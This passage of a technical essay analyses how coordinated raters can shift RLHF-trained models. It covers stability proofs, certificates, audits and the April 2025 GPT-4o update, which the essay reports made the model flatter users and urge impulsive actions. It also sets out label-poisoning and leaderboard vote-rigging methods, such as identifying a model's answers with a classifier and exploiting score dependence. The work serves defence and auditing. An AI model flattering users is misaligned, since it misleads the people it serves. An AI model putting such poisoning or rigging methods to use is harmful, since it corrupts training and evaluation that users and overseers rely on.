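The guarantees so far compare two training runs that start from the same reference model and use the same prompts and answers. After the first round, this may no longer be true. If five raters have shifted the first round's model a little, all the raters judge slightly different answers in the second round, and training may start from the shifted model.

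Suppose each round uses the previous policy as its reference model. Each round then multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so the rewards from successive rounds add up. If the five raters can shift every round's rewards by 0.2, they can shift the total by 0.2T after T rounds. At β = 1, the total variation distance is at most tanh(0.1T), which is 0.10 after one round, 0.46 after five and 0.96 after 20.

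Repeated training also brings back the jump at a tie. Suppose the original labels favour vinegar over citric acid by a reward gap of 0.005, and a shift reverses the gap. After one round at β = 1, the shift lowers the probability of vinegar only from 50.1% to 49.9%. After 1,000 rounds, the model recommends vinegar 99.3% of the time without the shift and 0.7% of the time with it.

### How a deviation carries over

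Let x_t be the deviation after round t, meaning the difference between the shifted and unshifted runs in the log-odds of some answer. In the simplest model, each round keeps a fraction a of the current deviation and the raters add a new disturbance d:

x_(t+1) = a · x_t + d

Starting from zero, the deviation after t rounds is d(1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1)). If a is below 1, this sum approaches d/(1 − a). With d = 0.01, the results are:

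| a | Deviation after 5 rounds | After 100 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.049 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |

A deviation of 1 raises an answer's probability from 50% to 73%. After five rounds, the deviation is almost the same for a = 0.99 and a = 1, so a company that tests only a few rounds can't tell whether it will level off. The value of a also determines how long the deviation lasts once the raters stop. It halves every round at a = 0.5, takes 69 rounds to halve at a = 0.99, and never shrinks at a = 1.

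The choice of reference model partly determines a. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, note that a KL penalty can refer either to a fixed base model or to the policy from the previous round. Suppose training uses both, with strength β₀ for the fixed model and β₁ for the previous one. The same derivation as for a single penalty gives the log-odds of answer A against answer B under the best policy:

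(β₀ · fixed model's log-odds + β₁ · previous log-odds + reward gap) / (β₀ + β₁)

If the rewards don't depend on the previous policy, a is therefore β₁/(β₀ + β₁). When raters shift the reward gap by g in every round, the disturbance is g/(β₀ + β₁), and the deviation settles at

g/β₀

A larger β₁ holds each model closer to the previous one, which slows the drift but doesn't reduce its final size. Without a fixed reference model (β₀ = 0), the deviation has no limit. The four rows of the table use β₀ = 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0, with g = 0.01 and β₀ + β₁ = 1.

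In a real pipeline the rewards do depend on the previous policy, because it generates the answers that raters compare. If raters respond to a deviation by rating it lower, *a* falls. If they get used to it and start to prefer it, *a* rises and can exceed 1, which makes the deviation grow exponentially. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of *a* for a deployed language model.

### Input-to-state stability

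Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability in 1989 to describe systems that recover from disturbances. A system has this property if, for every starting point and every sequence of disturbances,

size of x_t ≤ F(size of x_0, t) + G(largest disturbance)

The function F increases with the starting deviation and shrinks to zero as t grows. G is continuous and increasing, equals zero at zero, and grows without limit. The effect of the starting point therefore fades over time, and the system's final distance from the resting point depends only on the size of the continuing disturbance. For the recursion with a between 0 and 1, F is a^t times the starting deviation and G is the largest disturbance divided by 1 − a. No such F and G exist when a = 1.

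Here the state x_t is the difference between two runs, so its resting point is zero, where the runs coincide.

A system can return to its resting point whenever nothing disturbs it and still fail to be ISS. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable*, give this example:

x_(t+1) = x_t − 2x_t/(1 + x_t²) + disturbance

With a constant disturbance of 0.03, a system that starts at 0 never gets further than 0.03 from zero. If it starts at 100, the pull back towards zero is only 0.02 per step, which is less than the disturbance, so the system moves further away. The pull then weakens further, and the system never returns. Tests near the resting point would show a stable system.

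Many systems tolerate only disturbances below some size. Cui and colleagues call a system small-disturbance ISS if the ISS guarantee holds from every starting point as long as the disturbance stays below a fixed limit.

### What researchers have proved about gradient descent

*Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (Sontag, 2021) applies the idea to learning. A gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the disturbance is an error in the gradient. Sontag proved that the flow is ISS under technical conditions on the loss, and that a discrete-step version of steepest descent is too. These results fit coordinated shifts well, because changing labels changes the gradient.

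The 2025 theorem by Cui and colleagues covers ordinary gradient descent. It guarantees small-disturbance ISS under four conditions:

- The loss has a single global minimum and grows without limit as the weights move far away or approach the edge of the permitted region.
- Wherever the loss stays below a given level, the gradient has a finite Lipschitz constant.
- The length of the gradient is at least some increasing function of the excess loss, meaning the loss above its minimum. This generalises the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length is at least a constant times the excess.
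- The step size stays above some positive minimum and is at most 1 divided by the gradient's Lipschitz constant.

If the increasing function in the third condition has no upper limit, the system is ISS for disturbances of any size.

The penalised linear reward model meets all these conditions. Let D be the excess loss on the original labels, η a constant step size and e the largest change that flipped labels can make to the gradient. For this model, an inequality in the proof becomes

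D after a step ≤ (1 − ηλ) · D before it + (η/2) · e²

This is the earlier recursion with a = 1 − ηλ, so D settles at no more than e²/(2λ). Strong convexity then puts the weights within e/λ of the original minimum. Five raters who flip 100 of 100,000 labels change the gradient by at most 0.002, so at λ = 0.01 the weights end within 0.2 of that minimum. This is the same bound as before, but the ISS argument also holds if the raters change which labels they flip during training.

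Sontag's 2021 paper gets the third condition wrong for the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem, by stating that the size of its gradient is at least a function that grows without limit. *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* (Cui, Jiang and Sontag, 2024) corrected this with a one-dimensional case in which the loss is (z² + 1)/(2(z − 1)) for z above 1. The slope approaches 1/2 as z grows, so a constant disturbance larger than 1/2 can make z grow without limit. For this loss, the 2025 theorem guarantees stability only for disturbances below 1/4.

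Reward models have the same weakness if engineers leave out the penalty. Fitting a linear Bradley-Terry model is logistic regression on the differences between answers' feature vectors. *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* (Cui, Jiang and Sontag, 2025) proves a version of the guarantee for logistic regression, but only when the random noise is small. It also assumes that the data vary along every feature dimension and that no set of weights classifies every example correctly. The second assumption fails when a reward model can rank every comparison in its dataset correctly.

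Nobody has shown that training a whole language model meets the four conditions. Swapping two units in a network layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the minimum is generally not unique. The loss can also have local minima where the gradient is zero but the excess loss isn't, which violates the third condition. Engineers usually train with optimisers such as AdamW, which the theorem doesn't cover. Even a training run that met every condition would be stable only around the minimum of one fixed loss, and in repeated training the loss changes each round because the data changes.

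### When deployment changes the data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied the general problem in 2020 under the name performative prediction, where deploying a model changes the data it later learns from. For example, a traffic forecast can change which roads people take. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies their framework to reward models. A policy trained with one reward model produces answers, which become the next reward model's training data. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on the resulting data gives the same reward model.

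Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which repeated retraining reaches a unique stable model. It involves three quantities:

- q, the most that the data distribution moves per unit change in the model's weights
- s, the most that the gradient of the loss changes per unit change in the data or the weights
- λ, the strong convexity of the loss

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most qs/λ. If qs/λ is below 1, retraining is a contraction, and the distance to the stable model shrinks by at least that factor each round. In the recursion, a is at most qs/λ.

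For the penalised linear reward model, the policy bound gives a concrete version of this condition. This version assumes that both answers in each comparison come from the current policy, that training reaches the exact optimum with a fixed reference model, and that there are enough comparisons to make the effect of chance negligible.

1. Moving the reward weights by a distance u changes every reward by at most u.
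2. The policy then moves by a total variation distance of at most u/(2β). Each comparison contains two answers, so the distribution of comparisons moves by at most u/β.
3. A comparison contributes a vector of length at most 2 to the gradient, so the gradient changes by at most 4u/β.
4. Dividing by λ gives the largest change in the next reward model's weights, 4u/(βλ).

So a is at most 4/(βλ). At β = 1 and λ = 0.01 this bound is 400, which is too large to show that the loop is stable. At β = 5 and λ = 1 it is 0.8, so the loop is stable. With these second values, if the five raters flip 100 of 100,000 labels in every round, each round adds at most 0.002 to the deviation in the weights, and the total deviation never exceeds 0.002/(1 − 0.8) = 0.01.

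That is an ISS guarantee for an idealised pipeline, but the pipeline barely responds to people's preferences. With these settings, a policy trained on the 73% preference for formal answers gives the formal answer only 52% of the time.

The limit of 4/(βλ) assumes that changing which answers raters compare has the worst possible effect on the fit. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, the best fit without a penalty is the same whichever answers they compare, as long as the comparisons cover every feature. In that case, the value of a can be close to zero even when β is small.

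No ISS proof seems to have been published for a preference pipeline of the kind companies run. The closest work may be in robotics. *StROL* (2023) treats a robot that learns a person's preferences during an interaction as a dynamical system. It identifies conditions for stability, then modifies the learning rule to satisfy them for as many human inputs as possible. A company could usefully do the same by choosing a training rule that makes a stability proof possible, instead of looking for a proof afterwards.

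### An attacker who stays for the whole run

*Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, studies an attacker who intercepts comparisons while a system is still learning. The system compares each new trajectory, a sequence of actions, with a fixed baseline m times and converts the average result into a reward. The attacker leaves the results alone if the trajectory fits the behaviour the attacker wants, and otherwise replaces them with the results that worthless behaviour would get. The system gradually settles on whatever seems to bring the most reward, so it tries fewer trajectories that the attacker needs to mark down. In a simulation, the number of attacks grew more slowly than the number of trajectories.

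Their defence assumes a known limit C on how many comparisons the attacker can alter per trajectory. It raises every average result towards 1 by a fraction C/(C + m) of the remaining distance, so behaviour that the attacker has marked down still looks promising enough to explore. If m is large enough, then with high probability the defended system learns a policy whose true reward is close to the best achievable.

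With the constants from the paper's simulation, the required m is about 8 trillion comparisons per trajectory, and the attacker may alter fewer than one in a million. The simulated agent moves around a grid of 121 squares. Under attack, the defended system chose the best action in 97.72% of 25 million trajectories, the same percentage as the undefended system without an attack. This is weak evidence for the defence, because so few altered comparisons might not have misled the undefended system either, and the paper doesn't report testing that system under the same attack.

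The limit also applies to each trajectory separately. Five raters who supply all the comparisons on a rare prompt exceed any such limit on that prompt. Yang and colleagues point out that no algorithm can defend against an attacker whose influence has no limit.

### Collapse without an attacker

A stable training loop can still settle on a model that flatters its users. Input-to-state stability limits the loop's distance from its resting point, but it doesn't ensure that the resting point is a good model. A performatively stable reward model only has to fit the answers that its own policy produces.

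Gauthier and colleagues describe a failure they call alignment collapse, which can occur in repeated training even when the feedback is honest. The reward model overrates some answers, particularly where its training data contains few similar ones. The policy can't distinguish these errors from real quality, so it produces more of the overrated answers. Retraining may correct the errors, but by then the policy has often shifted to other answers that the reward model overrates.

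They trace it to a missing term in the training objective. Ordinary policy training treats the reward model as fixed. In repeated training the policy also influences the next reward model, because it chooses the answers that the reward model will learn from. Gauthier and colleagues model this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. They prove that a policy which took the response into account would maximise

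reward + steering term

For each answer, the steering term measures how training on that answer would change the reward model, and whether that change would raise or lower the policy's rewards. The proof assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex.

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds an approximation of this term. Suppose the reward model gives 5 points to an answer whose true value is 2. Training the reward model on that answer would lower the answer's reward, so FPO lowers its score in advance, in proportion to the 3-point error. It raises the score of underrated answers in the same way. The true value is unknown in practice, so a second version estimates the error from the reward model's last update. If that update lowered an answer's reward, the reward was probably too high.

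In a simulation with a known true value, ordinary repeated training first approached the best behaviour and then drifted away, while FPO ended close to it. The reward model had two layers of 32 units. With a larger network, of two layers of 256 units, the drift largely disappeared even without FPO. Keeping all earlier training data also helped, but enlarging the store of recent examples from 1 to 500 didn't help consistently. The benefit of a larger network fits the argument about a, since a reward model that can represent the true preferences depends less on which answers it is trained on.

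Gauthier and colleagues also checked their convexity assumption at 81 points during a training run of the small network, and it failed at every one. The simpler correction they use in practice still pointed in nearly the same direction as one calculated with the full curvature.

They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 steps, with one prompt per step. At each step the policy wrote eight short answers and learned from the one with the highest score. A Qwen model judged the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods:

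| Method compared with ordinary repeated training | Won | Lost | Tied | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with access to the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO with estimated errors | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

Only the second version is usable in practice, and its advantage is small. The reported significance tests account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs, and all training used a single random seed.

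The "true preferences" also came from a model rather than from people. A frozen copy of the same Llama model scored answers higher the more predictable the text was to that copy. Favouring such answers pulls the policy back towards its starting point, much as a KL penalty with a fixed reference model would. This pull could explain part of the improvement, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

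FPO also does not defend against poisoning, because both versions rely on the labels to determine which answers the reward model overrates. If a coordinated group has praised a false claim, the correction can push the policy towards that claim.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

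According to the second account, OpenAI combines several reward signals with different weights, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. In an early assessment, OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the users' ratings probably amplified the problem, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

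The tests before release mostly looked good, but OpenAI's standard evaluations didn't measure sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small trial with real users went well, and the company decided to launch. Such trials look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. The new reward signal used the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users too much would tend to do well in the trial.

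By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' impressions.

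The gain can't be calculated from this episode. OpenAI hasn't published the weights of the reward signals, the size of the change or a measurement of how much more sycophantic the model became. The company also changed the pipeline itself, whereas gain describes how a fixed pipeline responds to different feedback. Changing the pipeline can alter the model's behaviour even when the feedback stays the same. Suppose the main signal favours a frank answer over a flattering one by 1 point, users' ratings favour the flattering answer by 1.5 points, and the reference model gives both equally often. At β = 0.1, raising the weight on the ratings from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the frank answer's probability from 92% to 12%. The higher weight also makes the model more sensitive to any later change in the ratings, so a company that adds or reweights a signal has to recalculate its bound.

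The users' shared taste for agreeable answers was probably an unplanned coordinated shift, which capping each person's ratings wouldn't have removed. The episode also supports the earlier warning about testing changes one at a time, since OpenAI had tested the parts separately and blames their combination.

This episode is weaker evidence about repeated training. OpenAI describes a single update, which it withdrew within days, so the accounts don't show a deviation growing from one round to the next. OpenAI reset the deviation from outside the training loop by restoring the old version, which worked because the change was large enough for people to notice within a weekend. A deviation that grows by 0.01 per round would be much harder to notice, and by the time people did, the earlier versions might contain most of it too.

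## Certifying and auditing a trained system

The bounds so far hold for every possible dataset, which makes many of them loose. A company that has already collected its comparisons can instead ask how many of its raters would have to change their judgements to reverse one particular outcome. A certificate is a proof that no group of raters up to a given size can reverse that outcome, and an audit is a search for a group that can. If a certificate rules out groups of up to 19 raters and an audit finds 40 raters who can reverse the outcome, the smallest such group has between 20 and 40 members.

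### Letting separate reward models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed a certificate for image classifiers. Adapted to raters, it works as follows:

1. Assign each rater to one of 100 groups, using a fixed formula that depends only on the rater's account ID.
2. Train a separate reward model on each group's comparisons.
3. To compare answers A and B, let each reward model vote for the answer it scores higher, and return the majority's choice.

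Each rater's comparisons reach only one model, so a corrupted rater can switch at most one vote. Suppose A wins by a votes to b. At worst, F corrupted raters move F votes from A to B, which leaves a − F against b + F. A still wins if

a − b > 2F

If the models split 70 to 30, 19 corrupted raters can reduce the result to 51 to 49 but can't change the winner. A twentieth could force a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties by a fixed order, so the guarantee is 20 raters if the winner comes before the other answer in that order, and 19 otherwise. In the running example, five raters can't reverse any comparison that A wins by at least 56 to 44.

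The argument doesn't depend on the loss or the network, so it covers models that convexity proofs can't. It also doesn't need a cap on comparisons per rater, because a rater who submits 2,000 still affects only one model. Unlike differential privacy, it protects the specific model the company ships. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers prompts with a hidden trigger, provided the trigger works only when the attacker has poisoned some training data.

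The proof requires the other models to stay exactly the same, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each group and fix the random seeds. The groups also can't share anything that depends on the raters. If the company trained the common starting model on everyone's earlier comparisons, or discards raters who disagree with the majority, one person can affect all 100 models. People can also affect more models by opening extra accounts. Five people with 20 accounts each would affect about 63 of the 100 models if the formula assigned the accounts to groups at random.

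### Less data for each model

With 5,000 raters and 100 groups, each reward model learns from 50 raters and 1,000 comparisons instead of 100,000. Levine and Feizi measured what such splitting costs on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images of ten kinds of object. They also tested a version for attackers who can change only labels, in which every model may learn from all the images but sees only its own group's labels:

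| Groups | What each model sees | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half the test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Its own images and labels | 56% | 70% | 9 images added or removed |
| 250 | Its own images and labels | 35% | 56% | 5 images added or removed |
| 50 | All images, its own labels | 89% | 91% | 25 labels flipped |
| 250 | All images, its own labels | 86% | 90% | 124 labels flipped |

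In the first version, adding more groups weakened the certificate because poorly trained models disagree too often to produce large majorities. The second version suits preference data when the company supplies the prompts and answers and raters supply only labels. Engineers could then learn features from all the text and divide only the labels among the groups.

A better voting scheme may not greatly reduce the amount of data needed. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get a prediction right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If this is true, partition-and-vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each model uses the most data-efficient learner available.

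Splitting also reduces the influence of minorities. The 50 wheelchair users from the earlier example would land in about 40 of the 100 groups. Even if they changed the vote of every model trained on those groups, the other 60 models could outvote them.

Training 100 reward models on a hundredth of the data each need not take more compute than training one model on all of it, but every new comparison requires running all 100.

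### Why a certified comparison doesn't certify an answer

A company ships a policy trained on the output of its reward models, not the models themselves, and a certificate for each comparison guarantees little about that policy. Five corrupted raters could simultaneously reverse every comparison that the models decided by 55 to 45 or less, and the policy would be trained on all those reversals.

Averaging avoids this jump. If the reward is the average of the 100 reward models' scores, each clipped to between 0 and 1, a corrupted rater moves any answer's reward by at most 0.01, and five move it by at most 0.05. The earlier policy bounds apply to any reward with such a limit. At β = 0.1, they limit the total variation distance to 0.24, compared with 0.76 for the penalised linear model, and the growth in any answer's probability to a factor of 2.7, compared with 55. The bounds still assume that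 policy training reaches its exact optimum, and nobody seems to have tested this combination on a language model.

The alternative is to train 100 complete language models and let them vote on each token. Each vote depends on the text so far, so a certificate for a whole answer is only as strong as the closest vote in it. Suppose the models vote 90 to 10 that "vinegar" should follow "Fill the kettle with", but only 51 to 49 that the answer should begin with "Fill". One corrupted rater can change the first word, and the models may then never vote on "vinegar".

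Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, measured how many tokens of an answer such certificates cover. They split Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons into 20 parts and, for each of three small language models, trained a separate copy on each part with DPO. With plain voting, the certificates covered an average of about six tokens against one changed comparison, and half a token or less against nine. Adding a run-off between the two leading tokens raised these averages to about eight tokens and one token, respectively.

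These certificates are stated in terms of changed comparisons rather than raters. Ghitu and Wicker divide the data by comparison, so a rater with 20 comparisons could affect all 20 models, and even the certificate for nine changes wouldn't cover that rater. Dividing the data by rater would fix this without changing the proof.

A weaker certificate allows the answer to change but guarantees that an attacker can't make the models produce a particular harmful text. This guarantee extended to 20 to 25 tokens against one change and 8 to 9 tokens against nine. It covers only the wording tested, so the same dangerous instructions in other words would need their own certificate. Letting the models vote on five-token phrases takes less computation, but longer phrases tend to split the vote because each model writes something slightly different. Standard refusals are an exception, because well-aligned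 models word them almost identically.

Short outputs from a limited list are much easier to certify. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples of choosing a software tool, and had the copies vote. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples to alter the result. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. One graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3, although running the models in parallel would remove the delay.

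Voting also helped against a real attack that poisoned 10% of the comparisons, far more than any certificate covered. In one case, the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. Part of that drop may have come from shorter training, since each voting model was trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000.

No published work seems to apply a partition-and-vote certificate to a separate reward model with raters as the unit. Two recent papers certify reward models in other ways. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) certifies learning against an attacker who adapts during training, and tests this on a linear reward model with fixed text features. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates, for each answer, the smallest change in the reward model's parameters that would reverse whether training encourages or discourages that answer.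 It then gives less weight to answers for which this change is small. A guarantee about raters would also require a proof of how far raters can move the parameters.

### Searching for the votes that matter

The best-developed audits concern leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called LMArena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model, just as reward-model training fits scores to answers. But a leaderboard has only a few dozen scores, so researchers can refit it in seconds.

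Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how few votes they could remove to change the top model. Trying every subset is impossible, so they estimate each vote's influence from a single fit. Removing a vote between models i and j changes the list of scores by approximately

−H⁻¹ x (y − p)

Here x has a 1 for model i, a −1 for model j and zeros elsewhere. The result y is 1 if i won and 0 if it lost, and p is the win probability implied by the fitted scores. The matrix H describes how sharply the total loss curves around the fitted scores. The factor y − p gives upsets the most influence. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a defeat has 19 times the influence of a win.

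The method starts with the closest pair of models on either side of the cut-off and ranks all votes by their estimated effect on the gap between the two. It then removes the few most influential votes and refits the scores exactly. With about 50,000 votes, this takes under three minutes on a laptop.

Removing 2 of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, swapped the top two models on Chatbot Arena, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, a user had preferred a much weaker model's answer. On MT-bench, where mostly expert raters judged answers to 80 prepared questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's greater robustness to its expert raters and careful questions. MT-bench also compares only six models, so the leaders may be further apart.

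A flip found this way is certain, because the final ranking comes from an exact refit. Failing to find one doesn't rule one out, because the method adds up the votes' separate influences, which can badly underestimate their joint effect, a problem statisticians call masking. Suppose A has beaten B 98 times and lost twice. The fitted gap is ln(98/2), or 3.9, and the formula estimates that removing either loss would add 0.5. It therefore predicts that removing both would add 1, but removing both makes the gap infinite.

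*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the method to adding and flipping votes. On the same Chatbot Arena data, 3 flips or 9 added votes changed the leader. Its search needed 5 removals, compared with 2 for Huang and colleagues, and on a web development leaderboard it needed 179, compared with 18. Differences in how the two teams handled ties may explain some of the gap. Each removal count is only an upper bound, since fewer removals might also change the leader.

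### How much is due to close scores

When two models are nearly tied, a small change in their scores can reverse their ranking. This partly explains why removing two votes was enough to change the leader on Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues tested this by deleting all votes that involved the second-placed model, after which changing the leader required removing 38 votes. When they deleted the models in second to fifth place, it required removing 63. The close scores therefore explain much of the result, but 63 votes are still only 0.1% of the data.

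Confidence intervals don't protect a ranking against targeted removal of votes, because they describe random variation. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. Ranking models as equal when their intervals overlapped raised the number of targeted removals needed to change the result from only 2 to 29.

### Rigging votes, and the defences

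Someone who wants to manipulate a leaderboard usually can't delete votes but can add them. They must first work out which anonymous answers came from the model they are targeting. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), written with Chatbot Arena's developers, found that a simple classifier based on word counts could recognise a chosen model's answers with over 95% accuracy. In simulations, moving a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes. Collecting those votes took about 206,000 prompts because the site picks models at random.

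An attacker who votes only when the favoured model appears wastes most of the effort. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, exploited the dependence between Bradley-Terry scores, which means that a vote between two rivals also shifts the favoured model's position. Adding 20,000 rigged votes to a record of about 1.7 million raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on battles that included it. Some models rose after only hundreds of votes.

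In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found attacks that need no false votes. An attacker can write every prompt in a language that the favoured model handles especially well and then vote honestly, or enter extra copies of a model that the favourite beats more easily than its rivals do. Each kind of manipulation they tested could raise a model by up to 15 to 20 places, and together they could raise one by 45. Training pipelines that let users choose the prompts are vulnerable in the same way, and a filter for false labels can't detect these attacks.

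Researchers have tested several defences, and none fully works:

- Login, rate limits and CAPTCHAs make each vote more expensive. Without any defences, the main cost of the attack was about $440 to build the classifier. A rule against repeated prompts would add about $2.20 per prompt, or some $450,000 for the move from fifth place to first.
- Statistical tests can catch users whose votes look unusual. An attacker can evade them by following the public ranking in every battle that doesn't matter. Publishing a slightly falsified ranking exposes such attackers, but it misleads everyone else too.
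- Min and colleagues discarded votes in which a model with more than a 70% chance of winning had lost. Their best attacks still gained six or seven places. This filter also removes honest upsets.

Some of these defences don't carry over to training. The rule on repeated prompts hinders attackers only because they must work out which model wrote each answer. A rater who wants to teach a model a false claim can see which answer contains it by reading them. Login requirements and per-account limits carry over, as does the problem of people who hold many accounts.

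### Auditing a training pipeline

To audit a whole pipeline, engineers can plant coordinated shifts in a copy of the data, retrain, and measure how the model's behaviour changes. They should decide beforehand which behaviour to measure and how, since a team that searches through many behaviours afterwards will find some that changed by chance.

1. **Plant shifts of rising size.** Change the labels of 0, 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 raters, all in the same direction. Influence scores, added up over each rater's comparisons, can suggest whom to pick. The result depends heavily on the attack, and a clumsy one makes the pipeline look safe. Random flips are a poor test, and so are shifts in only one training stage.

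2. **Retrain from the first step that uses the raters' data.** That includes the rules for discarding data and the choice of β. Thirty full training runs may cost too much, so teams will be tempted to use a smaller model or to fine-tune the finished one briefly. Either can respond differently from the real pipeline. A single round also can't show whether a deviation would grow over many.

3. **Plot the response.** Measure how often the model shows the behaviour in answers it writes itself, not in two-option tests. Rare harm is hard to see. If none of 1,000 answers is dangerous, the true rate could still be about 0.3%. The curve may also stay flat and then jump, so a good result at 10 and 25 raters doesn't guarantee one at 50, or even at 18.

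4. **Repeat with different random seeds.** The runs with no planted shift show how much the behaviour varies by chance, and only a larger difference counts as a response. Averages can hide a rare jump. If a shift flips the model's behaviour in one run out of 20, five seeds will miss it 77% of the time.

5. **Compare the curve with the proved bound.** For the penalised reward model with λ = 0.01, β = 1 and 20 comparisons per rater, the bound on total variation distance is 0.10 for five raters, 0.20 for ten, 0.46 for 25 and 0.76 for 50.

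Suppose 25 raters raise the rate of some answer on one prompt by 60 percentage points. The bound is 46, so an assumption must be false. Perhaps training stopped short of the optimum, or the raters' data reached the model by a route the proof didn't cover. If the rate rises by only 5 points, the bound may be loose or the planted shift may have been weak, and the audit doesn't show which. The measurement still gives a lower limit on the pipeline's gain. If five of the 5,000 raters, or 0.1%, reliably raise the rate by 3 points, the gain is at least 30, and any proof of a smaller gain is wrong.
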